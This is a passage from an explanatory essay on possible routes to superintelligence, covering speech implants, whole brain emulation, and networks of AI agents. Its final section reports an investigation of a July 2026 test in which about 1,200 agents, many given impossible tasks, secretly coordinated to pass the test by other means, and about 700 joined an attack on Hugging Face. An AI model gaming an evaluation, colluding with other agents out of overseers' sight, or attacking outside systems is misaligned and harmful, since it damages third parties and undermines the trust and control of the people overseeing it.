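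*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark et al., 2026) is the most thorough record of everyday use. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the speech motor cortex of a man paralysed by ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimated which speech sound he was trying to make. A language model then found the most likely words in a vocabulary of 125,000. Over nearly two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, produced almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job.

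He reached the widely quoted accuracy of over 99 per cent when reading set sentences aloud at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed the words silently, which tired him less, he managed about 50 words a minute with 96.5 per cent accuracy. In daily life, 53 per cent of his sentences came out perfectly.

Neuralink, the implant company that Elon Musk founded, has put devices in more people. Its first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, is paralysed from the neck down and has moved a cursor by thought since 2024, as Vance, in *The Merge*, describes. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that several of the 21 participants in January 2026 could control a cursor at least as fast as people use a mouse, which is 8 to 10 bits per second. (One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options.)

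In October 2026 Neuralink announced that a participant in its speech study had reached 75 words a minute within a week. The Chinese technology site IT之家 notes in *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) that the figure comes from one person and that the company has not published a full paper. In November the company said American regulators had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that this is not approval of the implant itself.

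The table compares the main speech results with two older ones from the review article *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*. The table's last column assumes five characters per word and about one bit per character, because English is so predictable that most letters add little information.

| System | Words per minute | Words wrong | Bits per second, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
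| Earlier implant A | 62 | 24% | 5 |
| Earlier implant B | 78 | 25% | 6.5 |
| Card and colleagues, silent speech | 50 | 3.5% | 4 |
| Neuralink, October 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | 6 |
| Ordinary conversation | about 150 | – | 12.5 |

Implants have become far more accurate but not much faster, and none of these systems is as fast as talking. Devices that restore speech are still valuable, but a healthy person could exchange ideas with an AI more quickly by speaking into a microphone.

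Other companies are aiming for higher data rates. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports that the company's implant reached over 200 bits per second on its own benchmark. That would equal about 2,400 words a minute of speech, far faster than anyone has composed sentences. In September 2026 Paradromics announced that its first participant had used the device to talk to her grandchildren on the phone. Merge Labs, whose founders include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to build interfaces with much higher bandwidth by combining devices with biology. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Merge raised $252 million in its first round. OpenAI's announcement of its investment describes a long-term mission but gives no performance figures.

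### Whether a wider link would make anyone smarter

Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that connecting brains directly to computers mostly would not make people more intelligent. Eyes and ears already deliver plenty of data to parts of the brain that evolved to interpret it. Understanding the data is the slow step, so an implant that brought in more would not help much. People can also get most of an implant's benefits, such as perfect records and fast calculation, from an ordinary computer without surgery.

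More recent research supports him. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated how much information people convey through what they do. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, which at one bit per character is ten bits per second. They found similar rates for other activities that depend on movement, perception or memory. They estimated that all the senses together take in about a billion bits per second, a hundred million times more.

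In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) explains that the ten bits count only choices that change the outcome of a task. When someone turns a face of a Rubik's cube, the choice of face counts, but the many small finger adjustments do not. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that researchers dispute the figure and lists other estimates, such as about 35 bits per second for speech and 28 to 45 for reading. Even the highest of these is far below what electronic links carry, so the argument doesn't depend on which is right.

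The speed formula shows that even a perfect link might achieve little. Suppose a researcher spends 20 per cent of the working day typing to an AI and reading its replies. If an implant made that part instantaneous, the other 80 per cent would remain, so the researcher would work at most 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as fast. The true gain would be smaller, because people spend much of their reading time understanding what they read.

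One reply from those who want to merge with AI, some of whom see it as a way to keep people safe, is that people think faster than they can speak or type. Nobody has ruled this out. Jiang is sceptical but concedes that every existing estimate of how fast people think comes from people acting through their bodies, so ideas might flow faster inside the brain. If they do, better implants should eventually reveal it, because users would begin to communicate faster than fluent speakers, which they have not yet done.

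A better reply is that an implant could pick up things people never choose to express. It might detect that someone's attention has wandered, or that they have noticed an error before they can say what it is. The ten-bit limit covers only deliberate choices, so it doesn't apply to these signals. An AI partner that could detect its user's doubts could be noticeably more helpful. But people's brains prepare many words and actions that they then reject. If the AI acts on them all, it will often do what the person didn't want. If it asks for confirmation each time, the person has to make a deliberate choice, and the ten-bit limit applies again.

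OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) suggests that AI could interpret a person's intentions from limited and noisy signals. A few bits can be enough if the machine supplies the rest. For example, ten bits can pick one of 1,024 finished plans, and a person could in principle make such a choice every second. But a person or machine must first write the plans, and nobody can read 1,024 of them in a second.

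Some people also hope to write knowledge directly into the brain. Jiang argues that this won't work for physical skills. A pianist's brain activity fits that pianist's hands, muscles and years of practice, so copying the pattern into another brain would not produce another pianist. This argument is convincing for the piano but less relevant to superintelligence, which depends more on facts and ideas. Jiang doesn't address those. The speech implants in use don't test whether knowledge can be written into the brain, because they only read signals from it.

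### When a team is just an AI with people attached

A fair way to classify a human-machine team is to give the AI the same task without the people. If the AI passes the chosen test for superintelligence by itself, the team isn't a separate route to superintelligence, even if people approve every decision. If the team passes and the AI alone fails, the people made the difference, and the superintelligence is the combination of people and AI. The same comparison works for implants. If the AI would give equally good answers through a keyboard, the implant makes the AI more convenient to use but doesn't make the user more intelligent.

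Counting who does most of the thinking would sometimes give the wrong answer about what people add. In the shortlist example, the AI does nearly all the work, yet removing the person makes the research four times slower. A person could also spend all day reviewing answers and only make them worse.

People may also have good reasons to stay in a team even when they add no ability to it. They can set its goals and stop it if it goes wrong. Genewein and colleagues had a similar point in mind when they declined to define superintelligence by human obsolescence. This authority affects how a system uses its intelligence but doesn't make it more intelligent.

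A human-machine team could still be the first system to win the contest against tens of thousands of experts. It would do so if the AI alone fell slightly short, say by needing 14 months instead of 12, and people's judgement about what to try saved enough time overall to close the gap. The team would then be a superintelligence that needed both its human and its artificial members. It would probably need the humans only briefly, because a modest further improvement in the AI would let the AI win alone.

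## Judging whether an emulated brain is an alternative to AI

The people in a human-machine team limit what it can do, partly because nobody can speed up or copy a biological brain. Whole brain emulation would remove both limits by running a human mind as software. No laboratory is close to doing this with a human brain, so most of the evidence comes from worms, flies and small pieces of mouse brain.

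### From a preserved brain to a running program

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, divided the work into three stages:

1. **Scan.** A laboratory preserves a brain with chemicals, cuts it into extremely thin slices and images every slice under a microscope. The finest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so the images have to show details of about 5 nanometres.
2. **Interpret.** Software follows each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. This produces a wiring diagram, or connectome. Researchers then have to estimate how each neuron and synapse behaves.
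3. **Simulate.** A computer works out the activity of every neuron from one instant to the next, and the model controls a real or simulated body.

The builders of an emulated brain need to know how the brain's parts behave, not how the brain produces intelligence. If they reproduce the parts accurately, the intelligence should follow.

Scanning destroys the brain, so a laboratory that later discovers it recorded the wrong molecules can't rescan the same brain. Interpretation of the scan fails if the software loses track of a fibre between slices or merges two neurons into one. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo whose author made its rough estimates with AI help, reports that experts spent over 3.5 hours per neuron correcting such mistakes by hand in one piece of human cortex. At that rate, a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours.

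A brain simulation can only leave out details that don't affect what the brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that all details below some level are like this. Computers have such a level, since a program gives the same answer whatever the exact currents in the chip, but turbulent water doesn't, because small eddies change the large ones. Nobody yet knows whether brains have one, or where it lies.

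Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, count a model as an emulation only if it behaves like the original for the same internal reasons. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which might copy the writer's style very well but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

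An electron microscope shows the shape of a synapse but very little of its chemistry. As Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not their exact strength, how long a signal takes to cross them, or the neurons' electrical properties.

Some signals bypass the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated neurons in a worm's head with light and measured the effect on others, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from the ones the wiring diagram predicted. So even a perfect diagram of a very simple nervous system can give wrong predictions.

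The most serious gap is in knowledge of the rules by which synapses change as an animal learns. According to the memo, an emulation with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. To observe the rules directly, researchers would have to watch the same synapses for days in a living brain, but the microscopes that show synapses in enough detail work only on dead tissue. Researchers could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and examine them afterwards. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but it isn't clear how many would be enough.

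Small mistakes in these rules could matter a lot, because sleep, hormones and common drugs all affect how people learn. The memo suggests that a slightly wrong emulation might resemble the original person on long-term medication. Existing memories are also hard to recover. No team has yet won the $100,000 grand prize for reading a non-trivial memory from a preserved brain, in a competition that Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, helps run.

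A newer method, expansion microscopy, may close part of the chemical gap. It swells the tissue to 16 to 24 times its original width, so that synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. Coloured stains can then mark particular proteins, but researchers still have to know which proteins to stain.

### How much computing power it would take

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the memory and speed needed to run a human brain in real time at different levels of detail. The last column of the table compares their estimates with LineShine, the fastest supercomputer in the November 2026 ranking. LineShine performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

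| What the model tracks | Memory, terabytes | Calculations per second | Machines like LineShine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 1/2,200 |
| Firing of each neuron | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 1/2 |
| Electrical state of each part of each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 4,500 |
| The same, plus concentrations of small molecules | 1 million | 10²⁵ | 4.5 million |
| The same, plus proteins and gene activity | 10 million | 10²⁶ | 45 million |
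| Every molecule | 310 trillion | 10⁴³ | 4.5 × 10²⁴ |

Most experts at the 2007 workshop behind these figures thought that an emulation would need the detail in the second, third or fourth row. The computing speeds in those rows span a factor of ten million, so an emulation might run on one existing machine or need far more computing power than all the computers in the world provide.

More recent estimates are lower. The memo cites 1.4 × 10¹⁹, about 700 times less than the figure in the third row, for a model that divides each neuron into five electrical parts. Skipping idle synapses could bring this below 10¹⁸.

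Zanichelli and colleagues think, however, that memory and the links between processors now limit large simulations more than raw speed does. On a benchmark that moves more data around, LineShine manages only 0.022 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second, a hundredth of its headline speed. If a brain simulation were equally demanding, the model in the second row would run about 45 times slower than a real brain. In 2024, researchers used 14,000 graphics chips to simulate 86 billion very simple neurons, as many as a human brain has. The simulation ran about 120 times slower than real time.

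In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought the most likely obstacles to brain emulation were a lack of computing power and of money for scanning. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) instead identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the obstacle. The history of attempts to emulate the worm *C. elegans* supports this.

### What the simulations have reproduced so far

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl, but the simulation doesn't follow smells, seek a preferred temperature or learn as real worms do. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm moves in a realistic zigzag and responds to simple cues from its surroundings, but it can't learn because its synapses never change, and it doesn't copy any individual worm. Forty years after the wiring diagram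 was published, nobody has emulated this nervous system, which is one of the simplest known. That is strong evidence that a wiring diagram alone isn't enough to emulate a nervous system, at least a worm's.

Work on the fruit fly is more encouraging, partly because the layout of a fly's brain determines more of what it does. In 2024, researchers published the full wiring of a female's brain, which has 139,255 neurons. In September 2026, a map of a male's brain and nerve cord followed, with about 166,700 neurons. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date.

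Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple simulation from the female map. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set each connection's strength by multiplying its number of synapses by one constant for the whole brain. The model still correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. The researchers also shuffled the connection strengths as a check, and *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* concludes that the fly's anatomy alone tightly constrains what the simulation does. But the model had no body and couldn't learn.

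In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, connected a simulated fly brain to a simulated body, which walked, turned and groomed its antennae. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that this fly can't form memories. Its realistic walking is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill describes how his team attached the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, to the body of a fly and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically because the training supplied whatever the worm's wiring lacked. Mineault makes a similar complaint about videos of simulated flies playing computer games, which spread online in September 2026. The fly in one of them had learned a single music track and couldn't play any other.

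A better test is whether activity inside a model matches activity in a living animal. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) reports on a model that passed a version of this test. Researchers linked the fly's nerve cord to its 96 leg muscles and prompted the simulated fly to turn. Neurons running down from the brain then showed patterns like those in real flies making similar turns. When the researchers activated those neurons directly, the simulated fly turned. This is good evidence that the model captures how flies steer, though steering is a small part of what a fly does.

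Nobody has mapped a whole mammal brain. The largest detailed map from a mouse covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or 0.2 per cent of the brain, and contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) describes a supercomputer model of mouse cortex that scientists can use for virtual experiments. Without a complete map, such a model can't reproduce the brain of any particular mouse. The largest mapped human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of a brain, and experts have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

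### The price of a mouse and a human

Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $7 billion, and the 86 billion of a human $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* sets budget thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human. To meet them, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about $14 for a mouse and $1.16 for a human. The report forecasts that the price will approach $1 by 2030.

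Human labour used to account for most of the cost of mapping a brain. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, in which people correct the software's tracing of neurons. AI has since improved tracing so much that imaging and proofreading now cost about the same in small samples. If that holds for a whole brain, a mouse brain could plausibly be mapped for under $1 billion.

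The memo puts the cost of scanning a human brain with electron microscopes at around $100 billion. Faster expansion microscopy might do it for about $4 billion, but finishing in a year would take some 16,000 microscopes, and nobody has yet combined the fast optics with the necessary resolution. Both figures cover only the map, and working out how the neurons learn would cost extra. Most of that extra cost would be paid only once, since people differ more in their wiring than in their learning rules.

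The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports estimates of three to eight years for full emulations of a fly and a young zebrafish. For a mouse, imaging alone would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. A human emulation is unlikely before the mid-2040s, according to the memo. Earlier forecasts are a reason for caution. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* reports that the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised in 2009 to simulate a human brain within ten years.

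### How copying and speed add up

Suppose researchers solved all these problems and emulated one able scientist. A thousand copies running at 100 times human speed would do 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 researcher-years of work in a calendar year. That equals the labour of the 10,000 experts in the contest that Genewein and colleagues propose. The copies should also do well on problems that can't be split among workers, as a single fast emulation should.

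When the work can be divided, the two sides have equal labour, but the copies would probably use theirs less well because they think alike. Suppose that three-quarters of the variation in the quality of ideas depends on who has them, and a quarter on luck. If each of 1,000 copies had one idea, the best would be about 1.6 standard deviations better than the scientist's usual idea. The best of a dozen ideas from different people would beat their average by the same amount. Copying a brilliant scientist would give a higher starting point. Making 20 copies each of 50 different scientists would reduce the overlap in thinking, but would require 50 scans.

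Vinge raised a deeper objection in his 1993 paper. If someone ran a dog's mind at enormous speed, a thousand years of dog life would not add up to a single human insight. A fast human mind might likewise never have the thoughts of a truly better one. This is a good argument against treating speed as a substitute for quality. But people, unlike dogs, can write down what they learn and build on it. That is how they got from the first telescopes to spacecraft in four centuries without any noticeable biological improvement. Emulations would also be competing against human experts, so they could win without having any thoughts beyond human ability. They would fail only at tasks that required such thoughts, which the experts would fail at too.

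The figure of 100 times human speed is a bigger problem. A detailed brain model must update every neuron about every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and all its processors must finish one step before any can start the next. At 100 times human speed, each step lasts a millionth of a second, which is about how long a message takes to travel between two processors and back. The memo concludes that present hardware could reach about five times human speed.

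At that speed, 20,000 copies would do 100,000 researcher-years of work in one year. The memo estimates that each copy would need about 20,000 chips like Nvidia's H100, or 400 million in total. That is ten times its forecast for the world's total AI computing power at the end of 2026. At $2 per chip per hour, running them for the year would cost about $7 trillion. Hiring 10,000 human experts for ten years to do the same amount of work would cost about $40 billion at $200 an hour.

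Better chips and simpler brain models could change this. One well-known estimate is that a computer could match the brain's abilities with about 10¹⁵ calculations per second. If an emulation needed no more than that, a machine as fast as LineShine could in principle run about 2,000 of them. The calculation shows that an ordinary mind could become superintelligent through copying and speed alone, but not with anything like present hardware.

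### Whether an emulation is a kind of AI

There is a strong case for classifying an emulated brain as AI. It would run on chips, engineers would build it on purpose as a single product, and its owner could copy, pause or edit it. A law limiting large computing projects would affect an emulation in the same way as a language model.

The case against counting an emulated brain as AI is that nobody designed its intelligence. Its abilities would come from evolution and from one person's upbringing and education, and its builders might have no idea how they work. Nobody designs a language model's abilities in detail either, but AI developers do choose the network, the training data and the goal of the training, and they can start again if they dislike the result. Whoever scans a brain has to accept the mind in it. Some people hope emulations would be safer because they would begin with human values,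 but safety has no bearing on whether an emulation is AI.

The case for counting emulations as an alternative is stronger if the question is whether superintelligence must be purpose-built AI, because no developer designs or trains an emulated mind. A superintelligent group of emulations would run on computers without being purpose-built AI.

The distinction between an emulated brain and an AI would fade as owners modified their emulations. Because a faithful emulation is expensive to run, they would have good reason to train a smaller neural network to imitate it. That network would be an ordinary AI trained on data from a person. The memo's author guesses that such imitation could work for a few seconds of behaviour, but is much less confident about months or years of thought. Editing an emulation to make it cleverer would also replace parts of the mind copied from a person with designed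 ones.

Lab-grown neural tissue is the reverse case, a biological system that engineers build on purpose. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs and its collaborators reported that about 800,000 living neurons on a grid of electrodes had improved at the video game Pong. A human brain has about 100,000 times as many neurons. Larger pieces of tissue are hard to keep alive because they lack blood vessels, and oxygen seeps in only a short way from the surface. Even a brain-sized piece would lack both of the advantages that make emulation a serious candidate, because it would run at biological speed and nobody could copy what it had learned.

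### Brain-inspired AI could come first

Researchers can borrow ideas from brains long before they can copy one, and Sandberg and Bostrom listed brain-inspired engineering among the uses of partial results. Mineault points out that the repeated wiring behind a fly's eye closely resembles a convolutional network, which AI developers use to recognise images. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how developers can use the male fly's connectome as the layout of an artificial network, then rewire it and compare it with ordinary designs. To show that the fly's layout helps, their network would have to outperform one of the same size with shuffled connections. Tuthill's walking fly shows why this comparison is needed, because training got good results even from the wrong animal's wiring.

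The most valuable discovery for AI would probably be the brain's learning rules, because people learn from far less data than language models do. A developer who knew those rules could build them into a network of any layout and train it without scanning anyone's brain. Emulation also needs these rules, and finding them is its hardest problem, so solving it might produce a new kind of AI before it produced an emulated person.

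Emulation research may not speed AI up by much. The memo estimates that an extra $100 million for it would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience now contributes little to AI progress. AI currently does more for brain research than brain research does for AI. The latest AI tracing systems have cut the most important kinds of error at least tenfold, making it affordable to map whole cubic millimetres of mammal brain.

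## Recognising a superintelligence made of many AI agents

AI agents are programs that use language models to carry out tasks in several steps. If thousands of firms connected their agents for ordinary business reasons, the network's combined abilities could grow without anyone noticing. Emulating a human brain, by contrast, would take a deliberate and very expensive project.

### How a network could do more than its members

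*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that general intelligence might first appear in a network like this, as patchwork AGI. The simplest mechanism is routing, in which an agent passes each task to whichever other agent is best at it. If no agent can do the whole task, one can split it into parts that others can do. Agents might also buy skills from each other in a market. All of this depends on shared protocols, which are rules that let programs find each other and exchange requests. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent already do some of this.

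In their example, four AI agents produce a financial report. A coordinating agent, A, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income. Agent D runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

Routing and splitting have different effects. Routing gives a network a wider range of abilities than any one member has, but at each task the network is only as good as its best member, or slightly worse if the router sometimes picks the wrong agent.

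Splitting the work can also raise performance, as long as no single agent can do every step as well as the specialists. Suppose each of the four agents gets its step of the report right 95 per cent of the time, while a generalist working alone gets each step right 80 per cent of the time. The team would produce a correct report 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴), and the generalist 41 per cent (0.8⁴). If the generalist improved to 97 per cent per step, it would produce a correct report 89 per cent of the time and beat the team.

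### Why some people expect a network

The idea is older than today's agents. In 2019 Eric Drexler proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services. As Tomašev and colleagues summarise it, superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from coordinating many services, each with a bounded task, than from one all-purpose agent. Customers could combine services to get almost any thinking done, so nobody would need to build a general mind.

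Tomašev and colleagues argue that the most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents and for software that directs work among them. AGI would then be a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents rather than a single system.

Genewein and colleagues start with more capable agents, each matching a typical human. These could form group agents, such as fully automated companies, or trade in markets whose prices coordinate them. The agents could also be easier to direct than people. An AI chief executive could exchange messages directly with every worker, without the layers of managers that human companies need, although each worker would still have to do its own job well.

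Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas claim in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) that every earlier leap in intelligence was social. In their account, primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let people build on what earlier generations had learned, and writing and bureaucracy stored knowledge in institutions. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, and conclude that the accounting system was more intelligent than he was. They expect the next leap to come from people and AI agents combining in the same way.

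The history supports less than they claim. The usual explanation of the primate pattern is that life in larger groups favoured individuals with better brains, so individual minds improved too. The Sumerian grain accounts outperformed the scribe at managing grain, not at practically everything. People had to advance through cooperation because nobody could enlarge a human brain, but AI developers can also enlarge their models.

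Singer and Garzino Demo make a better argument in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), because it rests on the structure of hard problems rather than on precedent. A varied group tries more approaches and is slower to settle on a wrong one. For decades most researchers thought excess acid caused stomach ulcers, and one influential study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few people who kept working on bacteria anyway turned out to be right. A group can also include both cautious and speculative members, while one researcher would find it hard to be both.

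They also cite Hong and Page's theorem that a varied group can be expected to outperform a group of the best individual problem-solvers. The theorem assumes that whenever the group gets stuck short of the best solution, someone available can improve on its answer, and that everyone agrees on which solutions are better. These are strong assumptions for research, where judging an idea may be as hard as coming up with it.

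### Why one strong model might do better

A single agent has all its earlier work in one memory. Agents in a team have to compress what they know into messages, and every message leaves something out. Splitting a task among ten agents therefore adds workers, but each lacks some of the context it needs.

Developers can also build a network's advantages into a single model. Genewein and colleagues note that the output of one generation of AI can become training data for the next. If a network of specialists learned to write excellent financial reports, a developer with access to its records could train one model to do the same, and the network might be superior only until that training finished.

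Commercial incentives favour single models too, as Singer and Garzino Demo concede. Developers can reliably improve a single model by adding parameters, data and computing power. Public benchmarks mostly rank individual models, and a top ranking attracts investment, staff and customers. Developers get no comparable reward for building a good network of modest agents. Customers may still want cheap specialist agents, but a company can supply them within one product that looks to the buyer like a single assistant. Competition could therefore produce many agents without an unplanned network forming.

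### When extra agents help and when they hurt

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran controlled tests of how well teams of AI agents perform. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements: one agent alone, agents working separately, agents debating as equals, agents under a coordinator, and a mixture of the last two. Teams had up to four agents. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and limit on total steps, so a team couldn't do better just by taking more steps. They tested 260 combinations across six benchmarks.

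| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with a team, worst to best arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information across websites | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |
| Routine office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |

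The changes are relative, so the best financial teams raised the success rate from 35 to 63 per cent. The financial task is close to Tomašev and colleagues' example, and teamwork helped for the reason they give: one agent could study regulation while another read filings and a third looked at a company's operations.

The opposite happened in Minecraft. To make an object, a lone agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and finished. Teams spent their budget on messages about these three steps. They assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which took no time to find, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

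Averaged over all the tasks and team arrangements, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues also estimate that adding agents starts to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. Their results fit this rule only loosely. Some teams beat the single agent on office tasks, where its success rate was well above 45 per cent, and teams made a large gain on only one of the three tasks where its rate was below that. Whether the work can be divided seems to matter more. Some differences are too small to interpret. The best software teams, for example, scored one percentage point below the single agent, on 20 problems per model.

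If the 45 per cent rule is roughly right, better models will make teams pointless on today's tasks. But a superintelligence would have to solve problems that single agents mostly fail at, where teams have more room to help. Comparing teams with single agents on an equal budget also tests whether teams are efficient, but someone who badly wanted an answer might pay for ten times the work.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which the gains from adding agents levelled off or reversed as teams grew. The usual explanations are that agents repeated each other's work, thought too much alike and spent more effort on coordination. Nobody has shown that ability rises steadily from a handful of agents to thousands.

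### Whether copies of one model add anything

Adding copies of one agent is the cheapest way to enlarge a network, but copies tend to make the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the answers of any number of copies is no more accurate than averaging those of two independent agents. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that as researchers added copies of one model, the outputs overlapped more and performance levelled off, while varied agents produced less overlap and performed better.

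Agreement among copies can also be misleading. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), groups of AI agents replayed human groups' discussions of a well-known card puzzle and agreed with each other more than the humans had. When the researchers disguised the puzzle so that the agents couldn't rely on a memorised answer, nearly all the agents still agreed, but mostly on the wrong cards.

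Copies are more useful for searching. If each agent independently has a 10 per cent chance of finding an obscure fact, eight agents have a 57 per cent chance that at least one will find it. *AgentFugue* (2026) tested between one and eight copies of a small model on 100 difficult web-search questions. The copies shared partial findings through a common hub. Each agent became more accurate as the team grew to about five, and needed fewer searches because others had already done some of the work. The team's final answer also improved with size, whichever method was used to choose it. Eight agents probably did more work than one, so the gain may partly reflect extra effort, but the copies did continue to search in different directions.

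Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question whether copies with different instructions can achieve more together than they would by working separately. These experiments answer part of that question by showing that copies help where luck matters and a correct answer is easy to recognise. Copies help much less with judgement, because a thousand copies of a poor judge will mostly endorse the same poor ideas. Specialisation could change this, but Genewein and colleagues point out that today's agents often specialise only superficially, since many are the same general model with a different prompt.

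### Debates inside a single model

A single model may already contain something like a group. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, found that this text often resembles a conversation. They gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models for comparison, and used another AI to identify signs of dialogue in the text. After adjusting for length, the share of problems where the text contained both questions and answers to them was 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for its ordinary counterpart, and the share with shifts in perspective was 21 points higher.

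The AI judge also counted separate "voices" in the reasoning and found five in one chemistry problem, including a sceptic who questioned assumptions. The researchers tested the judge on transcripts of human debates with the names removed. It assigned words to the right speaker 82 per cent of the time with two speakers and 69 per cent with four, so its counts are informative but rough.

To test whether the dialogue helps, the researchers looked inside a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 for patterns of activity that usually accompany conversation, and found one that accompanied expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Strengthening this pattern raised the model's accuracy on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

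This shows that the pattern matters, but it is weaker evidence that dialogue does. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern improved accuracy by only about four points more than strengthening a non-conversational one. The surprise pattern also made the model check its work much more often, which a solitary thinker can do too. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found self-correction in 21 to 55 per cent of reasoning models' responses across seven model families, compared with 3 to 15 per cent for other models. But, as its title suggests, a behaviour can become more common without being a good guide to which answers are right.

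The training experiments are more convincing. When Kim, Lai and colleagues rewarded small models only for correct, properly formatted answers, the models' reasoning became more conversational. Models that had first practised on dialogues also improved faster than those that had practised on monologues, especially early in training. This comparison was fair because both groups had received examples of reasoning.

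Evans and colleagues treat these results as evidence that intelligence is social and that the future belongs to networks. The results support the rival view at least as well. If one model can argue usefully with itself, using voices that share the same memory, a developer can get some of the benefits of a group without assembling one. But the voices all come from the same training, so they may share blind spots that agents from different developers would not.

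### What 1,200 agents did in July 2026

The best-documented example of unplanned cooperation occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a computer-security test in which each should have worked alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and counted more than 70,000 messages and files from a period of about five days. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so they shared an interest in passing by other means. About 700 eventually took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

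The agents took on roles that nobody had assigned. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those sent while it was active. The recipients often delegated parts of their work. When the investigators traced 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that led back to this coordinator. The agents also adopted markers for claiming a resource or telling others to stop. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would produce information for the rest.

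Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This is an expert judgement, since nobody compared the group with a single agent given the same total computing. It is still important evidence, because the agents ran on only a few models, so their division of labour must have come mainly from their situations and messages, not from different training.

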